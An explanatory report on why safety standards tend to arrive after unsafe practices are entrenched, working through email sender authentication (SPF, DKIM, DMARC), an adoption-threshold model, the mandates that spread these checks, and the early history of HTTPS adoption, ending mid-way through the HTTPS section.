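# Safety standards that arrive after the harmful practice is entrenched: email, HTTPS, caller ID, Content ID, media provenance and AI

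## How an unsafe practice becomes entrenched before a standard exists

A technical safety standard is a published specification that many independent parties can implement in the same way to make an activity safer. Engineers have often written such standards only after millions of systems depended on the unsafe practice. Examples include email, web traffic, telephone calls, video sharing, synthetic media and cryptography. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments and companies are deciding when to write safety standards for systems whose capabilities change within months.

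The original email system let the sending computer state who a message was from and gave the receiving computer no way to check. In *Towards Understanding the Adoption of Anti-Spoofing Protocols in Email Systems*, Hu, Peng and Wang (2018) describe sending a message to their own Yahoo account from a forged US Citizenship and Immigration Services address. It reached the inbox without a warning.

Mail servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). In *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982), the sender supplies a return address with a command called MAIL. The address readers see is in a separate "From" line, and a forger can fill in either one freely. This design was reasonable for the first users. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) begins with a US government strategy paper that describes the early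 internet as a network for scientists "assumed to be uninterested in abusing the network".

By the time forged email had become a serious problem, honest people were also relying on the freedom to enter a sender address other than their own. In *RFC 5321*, the revised specification of SMTP, Klensin (2008) calls SMTP mail "inherently insecure" and warns that "fairly casual users" can fool a naive recipient. Yet Klensin also calls attempts to remove this freedom "largely misguided", because one person may legitimately send mail on behalf of another or want replies to go to a special address. *Computer Security*, a 2016 article from the physics laboratory CERN, similarly explains that the protocol permits forged addresses and that blocking every misused address would also cut off its legitimate owner.

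A practice is *entrenched* when so many systems and habits depend on it that it is hard for any one party to change it alone. The existing systems that still use the old practice are the *installed base*, and any fix must either work with them or replace them. Replacing them all on one day, which engineers call a "flag day", is occasionally possible. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), an Internet Architecture Board document, gives the example of American analogue television, which the Federal Communications Commission scheduled to end by 12 June 2009. Thaler considers a flag day impractical or even impossible when many parties must move.

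So the fix usually comes as a *retrofit*, added to a system already in wide use, where it must work alongside parts that lack it. Operators have to maintain both the old and new mechanisms, and the longer the overlap lasts, the more new systems go into service with the old one. Thaler also points out that the overlap doubles the attack surface, because an attacker can choose the weaker mechanism or force its use by pretending not to understand the stronger one.

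The message to Yahoo arrived years after engineers had published retrofits for email, so *adoption* needs separating from *enforcement*. Adoption means putting the standard in place, and enforcement means acting on its result, for instance by rejecting a message that fails the check. One of the retrofits, DMARC, lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) advise receiving servers what to do with failures. SIDN, the registry for Dutch domain names, lists three options in *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*: deliver the message anyway, mark it as spam or reject it. An owner who chooses "deliver anyway" has adopted DMARC without asking for enforcement. This was the usual case in the measurements that *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) summarises. Most policies did not ask for rejection, so receiving servers had no clear instruction to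 refuse a forgery. A rise in adoption can therefore bring very little protection.

### Four dates

Comparing email with telephone calls or synthetic media requires dates that mean the same thing in each case. This report uses four: when the practice came into wide use, when someone documented its harm, when the specification of a fix appeared, and when somebody with power over others began to enforce it. A *lag* is the time between any two of these dates, and it is only meaningful if both are named. The lag from wide use to specification roughly indicates how large the installed base was by the time the fix appeared. The lag from specification to enforcement measures how long the fix existed before anyone enforced it.

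Dating a standard and its enforcement takes some judgement. Engineers drafted DMARC in 2011 and published it in 2015, but only as an informational document. It became a formal standard in May 2026, when *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) replaced the 2015 text. For measuring a lag, 2015 is the more useful date, since any outsider could implement the published text from then on. Enforcement also seldom begins on a single day, so any date for it should be given with who was enforcing the standard and against whom.

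Enforcement tends to come from mandates or gatekeepers. A *mandate* is a rule, set by a government or a dominant company, that penalises those who do not follow a standard. A *gatekeeper* is a company that many others must go through, such as a browser maker or a large mailbox provider, and so can impose conditions on them. Gatekeepers can issue mandates without a new law.

### Why adopting alone does not pay

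Ozment and Schechter modeled why people leave good security protocols unused. In their model, each party waits to adopt a protocol until the benefit exceeds the cost, and the benefit depends on how many others have already adopted it. At the start hardly anyone has, so the first adopters would lose by adopting it, and the protocol stays unused even if everyone would be better off with it.

Ozment and Schechter illustrate a further problem with protocols that check identity. In their example, Bob checks signatures on his mail and receives an unsigned message under Alice's name. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything she sends, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob cannot tell which is the case. He can either accept unsigned mail and lose the main benefit of checking, or reject it and lose genuine mail from everyone who has not adopted signing.

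Hu and colleagues adapted this model to email. For a domain that handles mail, the benefit rises as more domains publish the records that make checking possible. The cost has a fixed part and a part that comes from dealing with domains that have not adopted, or have set things up wrongly, and this second part shrinks as adoption grows. They drew these relationships as curves, without equations. The simplest algebra with the same shape uses straight lines, so that a party adopts when

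b0 + b1·f > c0 + c1·(1 − f)

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, to make the arithmetic visible.

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| f | share of parties that have already adopted | between 0 and 1 |
| b0 | benefit of adopting even if nobody else does | 1 |
| b1 | extra benefit once everyone else has adopted; a party gets the fraction f of it | 6 |
| c0 | fixed cost of setting up and running the standard | 3 |
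| c1 | cost of dealing with non-adopters when nobody else has adopted; it falls to zero as f reaches 1 | 2 |

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives c0 + c1 − c1·f. Moving the terms in f to the left and everything else to the right gives (b1 + c1)·f > c0 + c1 − b0, and dividing by b1 + c1 leaves the *adoption threshold*, the share of adopters above which adopting pays for the next party:

f* = (c0 + c1 − b0) / (b1 + c1)

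With the example values, the threshold is (3 + 2 − 1) / (6 + 2) = 4/8, or 50%. The first party to move gets a benefit of 1 at a cost of 5, a net loss of 4. If everyone has moved, each party gets a benefit of 7 at a cost of 3, a net gain of 4. Below 50% adoption, those who have joined are worse off than if they had waited, and nobody else has a reason to join. Above 50%, each new adopter makes joining more worthwhile for the next, so adoption sustains itself.

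A mandate enters the formula as a penalty for staying out. Avoiding a penalty of 2 is worth 2 to an adopter, which is the same as raising b0 from 1 to 3, so the threshold falls to 2/8, or 25%. Cutting the fixed cost c0 from 3 to 1 also lowers the threshold to 25%, but somebody else has to fund the cheaper software, whereas a penalty falls on those who hold out. A penalty of 4 removes the threshold, since the first adopter then breaks even and every later one gains. Email was for a long time at the opposite extreme. Two administrators quoted in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (Hu, Peng and Wang, 2017), an earlier version of their study, indicated that domains generally faced no penalty for publishing no records.

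The formula also shows why it helps if Bob can find out whether Alice has adopted. A receiver that can look this up reliably can reject unsigned mail from adopters and still accept it from everyone else, so c1 drops to zero and the threshold becomes 2/6, or 33%. Ozment and Schechter hoped that signed records in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, would make this possible. A DMARC policy that requests rejection works in much the same way.

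A mandate does not have to cover everyone. In the example, a penalty that pushes just over half of the parties to adopt will bring in the rest without any further penalty. If a mandate covers too few parties, adoption does not spread beyond them. Ozment and Schechter describe how Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Merchants and banks complied, but by 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 of the certificates that HTTPS requires, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone.

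Some fixes avoid this problem because one organisation can get most of the benefit by adopting them alone. Ozment and Schechter cite SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote computer securely. People mainly used it to reach their own employer's machines, so a system administrator could order the change and get the full benefit almost at once. One organisation can't do the same for email, because much of email's value lies in hearing from strangers.

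### Network effects on both sides

In economics, a *network effect* occurs when the value of something to one user rises with the number of other users. The term b1·f is the network effect of the new standard, and c1·(1 − f) is the network effect of the old practice. For example, unauthenticated mail is worth keeping because so many people still send it. A retrofit has to overcome both effects, and each year of delay tends to strengthen the second by enlarging the installed base.

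Economists disagree about how hard it is to escape an entrenched technology. Ozment and Schechter report that Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's early models were discouraging for anyone trying to displace an inferior technology. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner reached a more hopeful result, in which identical firms always switch to a better standard, even from one already in wide use, provided that each knows what the others know. In their account, firms stay put because they lack that information. This result probably offers little hope for email, whose operators are numerous and very unlike one another. One administrator interviewed by Hu and colleagues was simply waiting for enough other people to adopt. Thaler describes the same incentive to delay, and credits the Internet Society with easing it for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, by persuading competing companies to turn it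 on at the same time so that none had to fear losing customers to the others. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) takes a similar approach to internet routing, simulating internet providers that adopt a secure protocol only when it is in their own interest.

### What the model leaves out

The 50% threshold in the example depends heavily on the straight lines. Ozment and Schechter drew their own benefit curve as a logarithm, which rises steeply and then flattens. Replacing the straight benefit line with their curve, while keeping every cost and benefit at the two extremes the same, lowers the threshold to about 11%. Nobody has measured which shape is right for email. The model is therefore a good guide to which way a penalty or subsidy pushes, but a poor guide to how large either must be.

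Some parties have no threshold. Hu and colleagues drew a separate graph for domains that host no mail service, whose names forgers can still use. Such a domain has no incoming mail to check, so its benefit and cost of adopting stay the same however many others adopt. With b0 = 1 and c0 = 3, it will never adopt unless a penalty or subsidy makes up the difference.

The algebra also leaves out errors. A check can reject a legitimate message, such as one forwarded automatically by a university account, and Hu and colleagues note that adoption therefore always has some downside for an email domain. If errors reduce each adopter's net benefit by 1 unit at every level of adoption, the threshold in the example rises from 50% to 62.5%. Errors do more harm to adopters who enforce strictly than to those who only publish a record, a difference the algebra misses because it treats adoption as a single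 yes-or-no decision.

Forgers adapt to what defenders do. In January 2026 Microsoft described phishing campaigns that reached organisations with complicated mail routing and badly configured protection against forged senders. Most of the campaigns used Tycoon2FA, a commercial service that supplies ready-made lures and infrastructure. Attackers could speed adoption of the protection by concentrating on organisations that lack it, or slow adoption by finding ways around the check, which would make it less useful to those who adopt it.

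Standards also change, and each revision can incur part of the fixed cost c0 again. The 2026 text of DMARC, for example, replaced one that organisations had spent eleven years deploying.

Finally, the model gives the share at which adoption sustains itself, but not how many years a fix takes to get there. Ozment and Schechter applied it to DNSSEC, the signed version of the domain name system. They expected subsidies, partial mandates and companion technologies to lead to widespread adoption, but did not say how quickly. In 2025, when DNSSEC was more than thirty years old, Misell, Steurer and colleagues were still measuring a scheme for getting it started, in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*.

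## Email sender forgery: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Hu and colleagues forged a message from the US immigration service. The recipient saw visa@uscis.gov in the "From" line, but the return address was attacker@attacker.com. The 1982 email protocol does not compare the two addresses. Engineers have since added three checks, which differ mainly in which address they examine.

### One forged message, three checks

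The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks an email's return address. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the computers that may send its mail in the domain name system (DNS). A receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether it includes the computer now connecting. If Hu and colleagues had written uscis.gov in the return address, the message would have failed, assuming that the agency had published a list. They wrote attacker.com, whose owner can list any computer, and the message passed. The result was correct, because attacker.com had authorised the computer that sent the message, but the recipient never saw that domain.

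DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature. The sender's mail service signs the body and some of the header lines with a private key, and names the signing domain next to the signature. The receiver fetches that domain's public key from DNS and uses it to check that nobody has altered the signed parts. A forger can also get past this by signing as attacker.com, which produces a valid signature, or by leaving the signature out. Like Ozment and Schechter's Bob, the receiver can treat a missing signature as suspicious only if the immigration service signs all its mail.

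ADSP, an early remedy for sender forgery, was a record in which a domain could state its signing practice. For *Security by Any Other Name* (2015), Foster, Larson and colleagues sent test messages to 22 large mail providers, and only one, 163.com, looked the record up.

DMARC checks the domain in the "From" address, which is the one people read. Here that domain is uscis.gov, so the receiver looks in DNS for a record at _dmarc.uscis.gov. If there is one, the message passes DMARC when either SPF or DKIM has passed for a domain that matches uscis.gov. Herr and Levine call this match *alignment*. Under "strict" alignment the two domains must be identical. Under "relaxed" alignment they need only belong to the same organisation's domain, so foo.example.com matches news.example.com. Nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

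The forged message fails DMARC because SPF passed only for attacker.com and the message has no DKIM signature from uscis.gov. The receiver can then check the domain owner's policy, which the DMARC record gives as "p=none" (no preference), "p=quarantine" (treat as suspicious) or "p=reject".

The table shows what happens to five kinds of message, assuming the domain in the "From" line publishes an SPF list, signs all its mail with DKIM and has a DMARC record.

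| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, sent directly | pass | pass | pass |
| Forged, with the forger's own domain as return address | pass, for the forger's domain | no signature, or a valid one from the forger's domain | fail |
| Forged, with the victim's domain as return address as well | fail | no signature, or a valid one from the forger's domain | fail |
| Genuine, forwarded automatically | fail | usually pass | usually pass |
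| Genuine, sent through a mailing list that adds a footer | fail, or pass for the list's domain | fail | fail |

DMARC covers only the exact domain. A forger can still register a similar-looking one, or put a bank's name in the display name, the free text that mail programs show beside the address. Herr and Levine place both tricks outside the standard's scope. They also warn that a pass means only that the domain's owner authorised its use, so a spammer with a correctly configured domain will pass.

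### Why forwarding and mailing lists fail

The cases in the last two rows of the table are the main reason that owners hesitate to ask for rejection. Many students set their university account to forward their mail to Gmail or Outlook. The return address stays the same, but the message now reaches Gmail from a university server that is not on the original sender's list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature generally remains valid. Herr and Levine therefore forbid owners who publish "p=reject" from relying on SPF alone.

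Mailing lists do more damage because they usually add a footer with an unsubscribe link, and any change to a signed body breaks the DKIM signature. SPF can't make up for this. If the list keeps the author's return address, the message comes from a server that the author's domain hasn't authorized. If the list uses its own return address, SPF passes for the list's domain, which doesn't align with the author's. One administrator told Hu and colleagues that DKIM is fragile even without mailing lists, since rewrapping a message's lines can invalidate its signature.

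The harm can fall on another subscriber to a mailing list. Suppose Alice's domain publishes "p=reject" and she posts to a list that Bob subscribes to. Bob's mail server obeys the policy and refuses the message. The list software records only that mail to Bob bounced, so it may treat his address as dead and unsubscribe him.

List operators have responded by rewriting the "From" line. Some replace the author's address with the list's own, and others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. According to Herr and Levine, all mailing list software has adopted such workarounds in the ten years since large consumer mail systems began to publish "p=reject". Lists now routinely alter the address that DMARC exists to protect. Engineers have tried for a decade to find a better method, notably the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) protocol, but none has come into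 wide use.

Herr and Levine deal with the problem by weakening the meaning of "reject". They say receivers must not refuse a message only because the sender's domain has published "p=reject", and should weigh other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending pattern. They also say domain owners whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "p=reject". They admit that few receivers make such allowances and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

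### The failed attempt of 2004

Engineers tried to agree on a standard for checking email senders more than ten years before the DMARC specification of 2015. In *2004* (2004), a review of the year for CircleID, the software architect Yakov Shafranovich traces the effort to RMX, a proposal that the German engineer Hadmut Danisch published in early 2003, when spam was growing quickly. Several variants followed. By spring 2004, two had sizeable support: SPF, whose best-known author was Meng Wong, and Microsoft's Caller-ID.

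In March 2004 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, chartered a working group called MARID to choose a common method and submit it by August. The group's main candidate was Sender ID, which merged SPF with Microsoft's scheme.

The two halves of Sender ID fitted together badly. SPF authenticated the path between servers, which users never see. Microsoft wanted to authenticate the message as the end user saw it, because it sold more mail programs than mail servers and financial companies were pressing for protection against forgery. Many participants doubted that Sender ID could do this by checking the path a message had taken.

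Microsoft had also applied for patents on parts of Sender ID, which it offered to license for free. On 2 September, the Apache Software Foundation announced in an open letter, *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004), that its projects, including the widely used spam filter SpamAssassin, would not implement the scheme. Anyone who receives open-source software may modify it and pass it on with the same rights, but Microsoft's licence was non-transferable, and anyone who wanted to redistribute the software had to contact Microsoft directly. The Debian Project, which produces a free operating system, also objected. Apache further criticised the rush to adopt a standard with so little experience in the field.

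The group closed on 22 September, a little over six months after it opened. Hardie (2004) put technical disagreement first in the closing message, *IETF MARID Working Group to Close*. Participants had disagreed from the outset about what the DNS record should contain and how receivers should check it, and data from existing deployments had not made either choice "obviously superior". Licensing had made the trade-offs harder to judge. Shafranovich gives more weight to the patents and calls the Apache and Debian letters a major factor in the decision to close. The two accounts are compatible, but Hardie's suggests that a better licence would not have been enough.

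Hardie proposed that the competing designs go ahead as experiments and that the IETF review them after some real use. That was reasonable given the lack of evidence, but it was slow. SPF became an IETF standard in 2014, ten years after MARID closed. DKIM, which grew out of Yahoo's DomainKeys, took seven years. Shafranovich reports that the engineers working on signatures at the IETF kept their work quiet to avoid MARID's troubles.

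It is hard to say how much forgery an agreement in 2004 would have prevented. Fewer mail systems would have needed to change, but Sender ID judged a message by the path it had taken, so it would probably have had the same trouble with forwarding that SPF has.

RFC 7489, the informational document that described DMARC in 2015, came out without IETF consensus through the Independent Submissions Editor, a channel for documents from outside the IETF's own work. An IETF working group then spent years on the revision, RFC 9989, which Herr and Levine edited and which was published in May 2026. It is the first version of DMARC on the standards track, at the entry level called Proposed Standard.

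Some of the changes respond to problems with the 2015 version. That version had a "pct" setting that let a domain owner request strict treatment for a share of failing messages, such as 20%, and raise it gradually. Receivers usually applied the setting inaccurately unless the value was 0 or 100, so the revision replaces it with a simple test mode. The 2015 version also had only two paragraphs on how to deploy DMARC. The revision explains each step and its risks, including the advice against "p=reject" for domains with ordinary users.

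### Adoption before the mandates

In 2015, Foster and colleagues measured the top million domains in the ranking kept by the web-traffic company Alexa and found that 42.26% had SPF records and 0.97% had DMARC records. Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement in January 2018 and found 44.9% and 5.1%. SPF adoption had barely increased, and DMARC was still rare despite growing fivefold.

Counting domains understates how many people these records covered, because a few providers hold most of the mailboxes. Foster and colleagues also weighted providers by their number of users in a leaked database of Adobe customers. Hotmail, Gmail and Yahoo accounted for 63% of those users. By this measure, DMARC covered 68% of users in 2015, although three-quarters of that coverage came from domains with a policy of "none".

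Receivers also did little with the records. Almost all of the 22 providers looked up the SPF list when a test message arrived, but only 10 acted on a failure, and half of those put the message in the spam folder. Eleven looked up the DKIM key, but only three of them sent messages with invalid signatures to spam, and none rejected them.

Hu and colleagues wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains to find out why they were so slow to adopt the protocols. Nine took part, seven by answering open questions in writing and two in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. They worked for universities, advertising services, a payment system, a web host and an online community, and one asked to keep the type of institution secret.

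The researchers also examined the mail systems of the other eight. Seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for the mail they sent.

The administrators explained the difference by who benefits. Checking incoming mail protects an administrator's own users, while publishing a record mainly helps other mail services protect theirs. One administrator said, "I am not motivated to set up SPF," and was more interested in getting the people who write to the service's customers to set it up. Publishing a record improves the publisher's reputation, but the administrators considered this a vague reward. Banks and social networks have a stronger motive to publish because forgers like to impersonate them.

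Domains that handle no mail should have the least incentive to publish an SPF record, and the 2018 figures support this. Of the million domains, 79% had a mail server, and 54.3% of those had an SPF record. The rate across all million was 44.9%, which implies that only about a tenth of the domains without a mail server had an SPF record.

Publishing the records also took work that outsiders can easily overlook. Departments of a large university may buy their own email marketing tools without telling the central computing office, which has to find all these tools before it can safely ask receivers to reject unauthenticated mail. Some administrators depended on another organisation to change their DNS records. One administrator said it's sometimes easier to pull a message out of the spam folder than to ask its sender to fix an SPF record.

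Nine volunteers out of 4,000 are too few to show how common any of these reasons is, and Hu and colleagues present the study as qualitative. But the researchers measured the gap between checking and publishing directly, so it doesn't depend on what the administrators said.

### Mandates from a government and three companies

The US government acted first. On 16 October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security issued *BOD 18-01*, a compulsory order to civilian federal agencies. Agencies had 90 days to give every domain valid SPF and DMARC records. The DMARC policy could be "none" at that stage if the record named an address to receive reports, but within a year it had to be "reject". Agencies reported their progress every 30 days, and the department scanned their domains to check.

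Agari, an email security company, found that 34% of federal agencies used DMARC in November 2017 and 47% in December, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*. Agari's founder, Patrick Peterson, later told the magazine that an "81 percent result" had far exceeded expectations. That figure may include agencies whose DMARC records didn't ask receivers to reject forged mail, so it is better evidence that agencies published records than that they requested rejection. The rise from November to December alone was more than twice the rise among the top million domains over three years.

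In 2022 Google started to require some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75%. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that figure while announcing stricter rules for bulk senders (those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail). The rules took effect in February 2024, and Yahoo backed them.

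Bulk senders must now pass both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the "From" line, and publish a DMARC record, for which "p=none" is enough. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google may delay or refuse misaligned mail, or send it to spam. Senders without a DMARC record lose access to help with delivery problems, and Google may slow their mail. Forwarded and mailing list messages are exempt from alignment. Google introduced the penalties gradually and stepped them up in November 2025, more than two years after the announcement.

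Microsoft followed with similar rules for its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, again with a threshold of 5,000 messages a day. It announced them on 2 April 2025 (Puneeth, 2025, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*) and began enforcing them on 5 May, whereas Google had given senders four months' notice. One sender called Microsoft's timetable "absurdly short", because senders also have complicated mail systems that make compliance difficult.

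Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats the figures Google published for the effect of Google's 2024 rules. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, also counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

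These effects are large, but Google's figures don't measure how much less forged mail people received. Unauthenticated messages can be legitimate, and forged ones can pass authentication, as the "pass" for attacker.com shows. Much of the fall probably came from legitimate senders who fixed their settings. This is still useful to receivers, because the remaining unauthenticated mail becomes more suspicious.

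### Half the publishers ask for nothing

The most recent count is in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026). Berezin scans the top million domains in the Tranco ranking daily, using DNS data from the OpenINTEL project. On 18 July 2026, 458,467 of these domains published a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those that did asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

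| Share of the top million domains | 2015 (Foster and colleagues) | 2018 (Hu and colleagues) | 2026 (Berezin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an SPF record | 42.3% | 44.9% | about 62% |
| Publish a DMARC record | 1.0% | 5.1% | about 46% |
| Publish a DMARC policy of quarantine or reject | 0.24% | no figure | about 22% |

The studies used different rankings of popular domains, which could explain small differences between the columns but not the large growth in DMARC. Berezin writes that the standard became "a formality rather than a protection", which seems too harsh. About 215,000 popular domains now have DMARC policies that request action against forgeries, up from about 2,400 in 2015. They make up nearly half of the popular domains that publish DMARC, up from a quarter.

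The share of DMARC publishers with a policy stricter than "none" has stopped rising and has recently fallen, while domains have continued to publish records. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that owners are relaxing their policies, since new publishers who start at "none" would lower the share even if no existing policy changed.

The most common record in the data is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, which 58,064 domains publish exactly. Another 32,682 omit the final semicolon. Together, these domains make up a fifth of all DMARC publishers. Both versions set a policy of no action against mail that fails DMARC, and neither includes a reporting address, so the owners don't learn who is forging their domain. Berezin thinks they are starter records that people copied to satisfy a checklist and never looked at again, which is plausible. The version without the final semicolon is also the sample record in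 Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, the help page for senders whose mail has bounced.

The bulk-sender rules explain much of why so many owners stopped there. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft penalised having no record, and adoption rose steeply, as the adoption model predicts, but they did not penalise staying at "none". Owners considering a stricter policy still face the incentives that the nine administrators described. It mostly protects strangers, while any legitimate message that goes missing is the owner's problem. It also takes much more work. Publishing a record takes one line in DNS, but asking receivers to reject mail that fails the checks means first finding every service that sends mail in the organisation's name.

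Google may refuse or filter a bulk sender's misaligned mail whatever policy the domain owner has set, so Gmail may catch forgeries of a large sender's domain even at "p=none". But that protection depends on the receiver having such a rule, and Google's rule covers only personal Gmail accounts, not organisations that pay Google to host their mail.

### The case for starting at "none"

There is a good argument for the lenient rule. Herr and Levine advise domain owners to begin at "none" because, in all but the simplest organisations, somebody will have overlooked a server or a contract with an outside sender. Participating receivers can send the owner daily summaries of mail sent under the domain's name. The owner uses them to find legitimate mail that fails the DMARC check, fixes the problem, and only then asks for stricter treatment. This may take many months.

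Asked in the comments on *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025) why it had not required a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject", Microsoft said it intends to move towards stricter authentication over time, without major disruption. A mailbox provider that required "reject" from the first day would have blocked a great deal of legitimate mail, and might have had to withdraw the rule.

The argument depends on two conditions that the company rules leave out. One is that domain owners collect the reports. Herr and Levine define "monitoring mode" as a policy of "none" with reports coming in, and CISA calls "none" a temporary setting that is "only meaningful when coupled with reporting". By either standard, the fifth of publishers whose record sets "none" without requesting reports are not monitoring anything.

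The other condition is that somebody eventually asks for the next step. The 2017 directive also began at "none", but it required a reporting address and set a date for "reject". Google and Microsoft could also have required a reporting address at little risk, because it does not affect which messages get through.

Copying the deadline would have been harder, because the department had authority over the agencies it ordered to reject and could help them, whereas Google's rules apply to millions of organisations. Some of these run mailing lists or have users who post to them, and the IETF standard now advises those domains against "p=reject", so some owners have been right to choose a weaker policy. They could still use "quarantine", which Herr and Levine suggest trying for at least a month after a month at "none", but messages sent to the spam folder may never be read. Enforcement by 100%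 of domains is therefore the wrong target, and nobody has worked out what the target should be.

### Two large hosts and many small servers

Mailbox providers can impose such conditions because so much mail passes through them, and their share is growing. According to Berezin, the proportion of popular mail-receiving domains that run their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next largest named provider has 1.9%. The Google and Microsoft figures count organisations that use them as a host and exclude personal accounts at Gmail and Outlook.com.

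The trend is probably somewhat stronger than the figures show, because some companies use a commercial filtering service under their own server name, and Berezin's method counts them as running their own. Berezin also worries about resilience, since a fault or a change of filtering rules at either company would affect more than a third of these domains at once.

This migration was well under way before 2024, so the sender rules did not start it, but they may add to the pressure on those who remain independent. Anyone who sends fewer than 5,000 messages a day is exempt from the bulk-sender conditions but must still meet Google's earlier requirement for some form of authentication and get past filters that Berezin describes as tuned for a world of two big providers.

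Sean Kamath, who runs two small mail servers for relatives, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article that Gmail usually marks Kamath's mail as spam and that Hotmail reports the server is on a block list. Kamath has considered changing the DMARC policy from "none" to "quarantine" but fears that this would make delivery worse, and has no time to set up a system to process the reports. This helps explain why a small operator might leave the policy at "none", when a company with a mail team could spend a few months on the change. The comment does not show that DMARC causes the delivery problems.

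Berezin replied that free software that takes an evening to set up can handle the reports, and recommended starting with "quarantine" for 25% of failing mail. The IETF had dropped that percentage setting two months before the July snapshot.

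## Unencrypted web traffic and the move to HTTPS

Website owners could encrypt their traffic early in the web's history. Tim Berners-Lee invited the public to try the web in August 1991, and by July 1995 the browser company Netscape was selling server software that encrypted connections. Yet in 2014, Firefox users still loaded fewer than 30% of pages over encrypted connections, according to *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study by Firefox's maker, Mozilla.

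Network effects, which slowed the adoption of email security standards, were weak for HTTPS. An encrypted connection involves one site and one visitor, and browsers already supported it, so a site owner gained little by waiting for other sites to switch. But the owner paid the fixed cost (c0 in the adoption model) while visitors got most of the privacy benefit, and for years few owners or visitors thought ordinary pages needed encryption.

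### What HTTP exposes and what a certificate adds

Plain HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, sends readable text between browser and server. Anyone who controls a link on the route, such as the owner of a café's wifi network or an internet provider, can read or change the pages and passwords that pass through. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) mentions internet providers that insert advertisements, network devices that insert malicious code, and governments that censor pages or carry out mass surveillance.

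HTTPS sends the same HTTP messages through an encrypted channel. The channel originally used Netscape's SSL protocol, which was succeeded by TLS (Transport Layer Security). Someone between the browser and the site can no longer read or alter a page, but can still see how much data passes and often the site's name. HTTPS does not fix flaws in the site itself.

Encryption does little good if the browser is connected to an impostor. The server therefore presents a certificate, a file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key and carries the digital signature of a *certificate authority* (CA). Browser makers decide which CAs their browsers trust. For the most common kind of certificate, the CA confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name, so a fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. CAs also sell certificates for which they check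 a company's registration documents, but users don't notice the difference, and by 2019 the main browsers were phasing out its display.

In mid-2015 the five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain, and $766 for a "wildcard" covering its subdomains too. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011 but charged to cancel them. That became a problem when Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, forced many sites to cancel their certificates.

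The work of getting a certificate was as much of a deterrent as the price. An administrator had to generate a private key, create a request, prove control of the domain by the CA's chosen method, wait (sometimes for days) and then configure the server. Usability studies found that installation often took more than an hour even when the CA issued the certificate at once. The administrator had to repeat all this when the certificate expired, typically after a year. A 2013 study found that owners had correctly configured only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers, and had set up about 13% so badly that some visitors could not open the site. About 20% of certificates expired before their owners renewed them.

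### Why most sites stopped at payments

Kaufman's *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018) uses dated documents to trace what people thought HTTPS was for. In 1995 Netscape charged $1,495 for its basic server and $5,000 for one that could also handle credit card numbers securely. Ten years later, typical advice was to keep using sites that did not encrypt logins, but to have a separate password for them.

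Some banks made their logins less secure. Three of the five largest in the United States put login forms on unencrypted home pages. The forms sent passwords over an encrypted connection, but an attacker between the bank and the customer could alter the page and have the password sent elsewhere. Bank of America told customers that it used an unencrypted home page to give them the fastest access to it.

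Speed was a common reason not to adopt HTTPS. When Gmail offered encryption for the whole session in July 2008, Google made it optional because it could slow mail down. Shared hosting was another obstacle. A server with many sites at one internet address has to know which site a visitor wants before it can present the right certificate, and the original protocol gave it no way to find out. Engineers published an extension in 2003 that solved this, but only for visitors whose software supported it. In July 2013, 41% of Android devices still ran versions that lacked that support.

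### Firesheep and Snowden

After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a *cookie*, a short piece of data that the browser returns with each later request so that the site recognises the user. If a site encrypted only its login page, the browser sent the cookie unencrypted. By 2010 many people were connecting over open wifi, where anyone nearby could copy the cookie.

In October 2010 a Firefox extension called Firesheep made it easy for someone in a café to collect other customers' cookies and impersonate them on Facebook or Twitter. The attack was old but had previously taken some skill. In January 2011 Facebook announced an option to use HTTPS throughout, and Twitter followed in March. In October 2011 Google made encrypted search the default for logged-in users.

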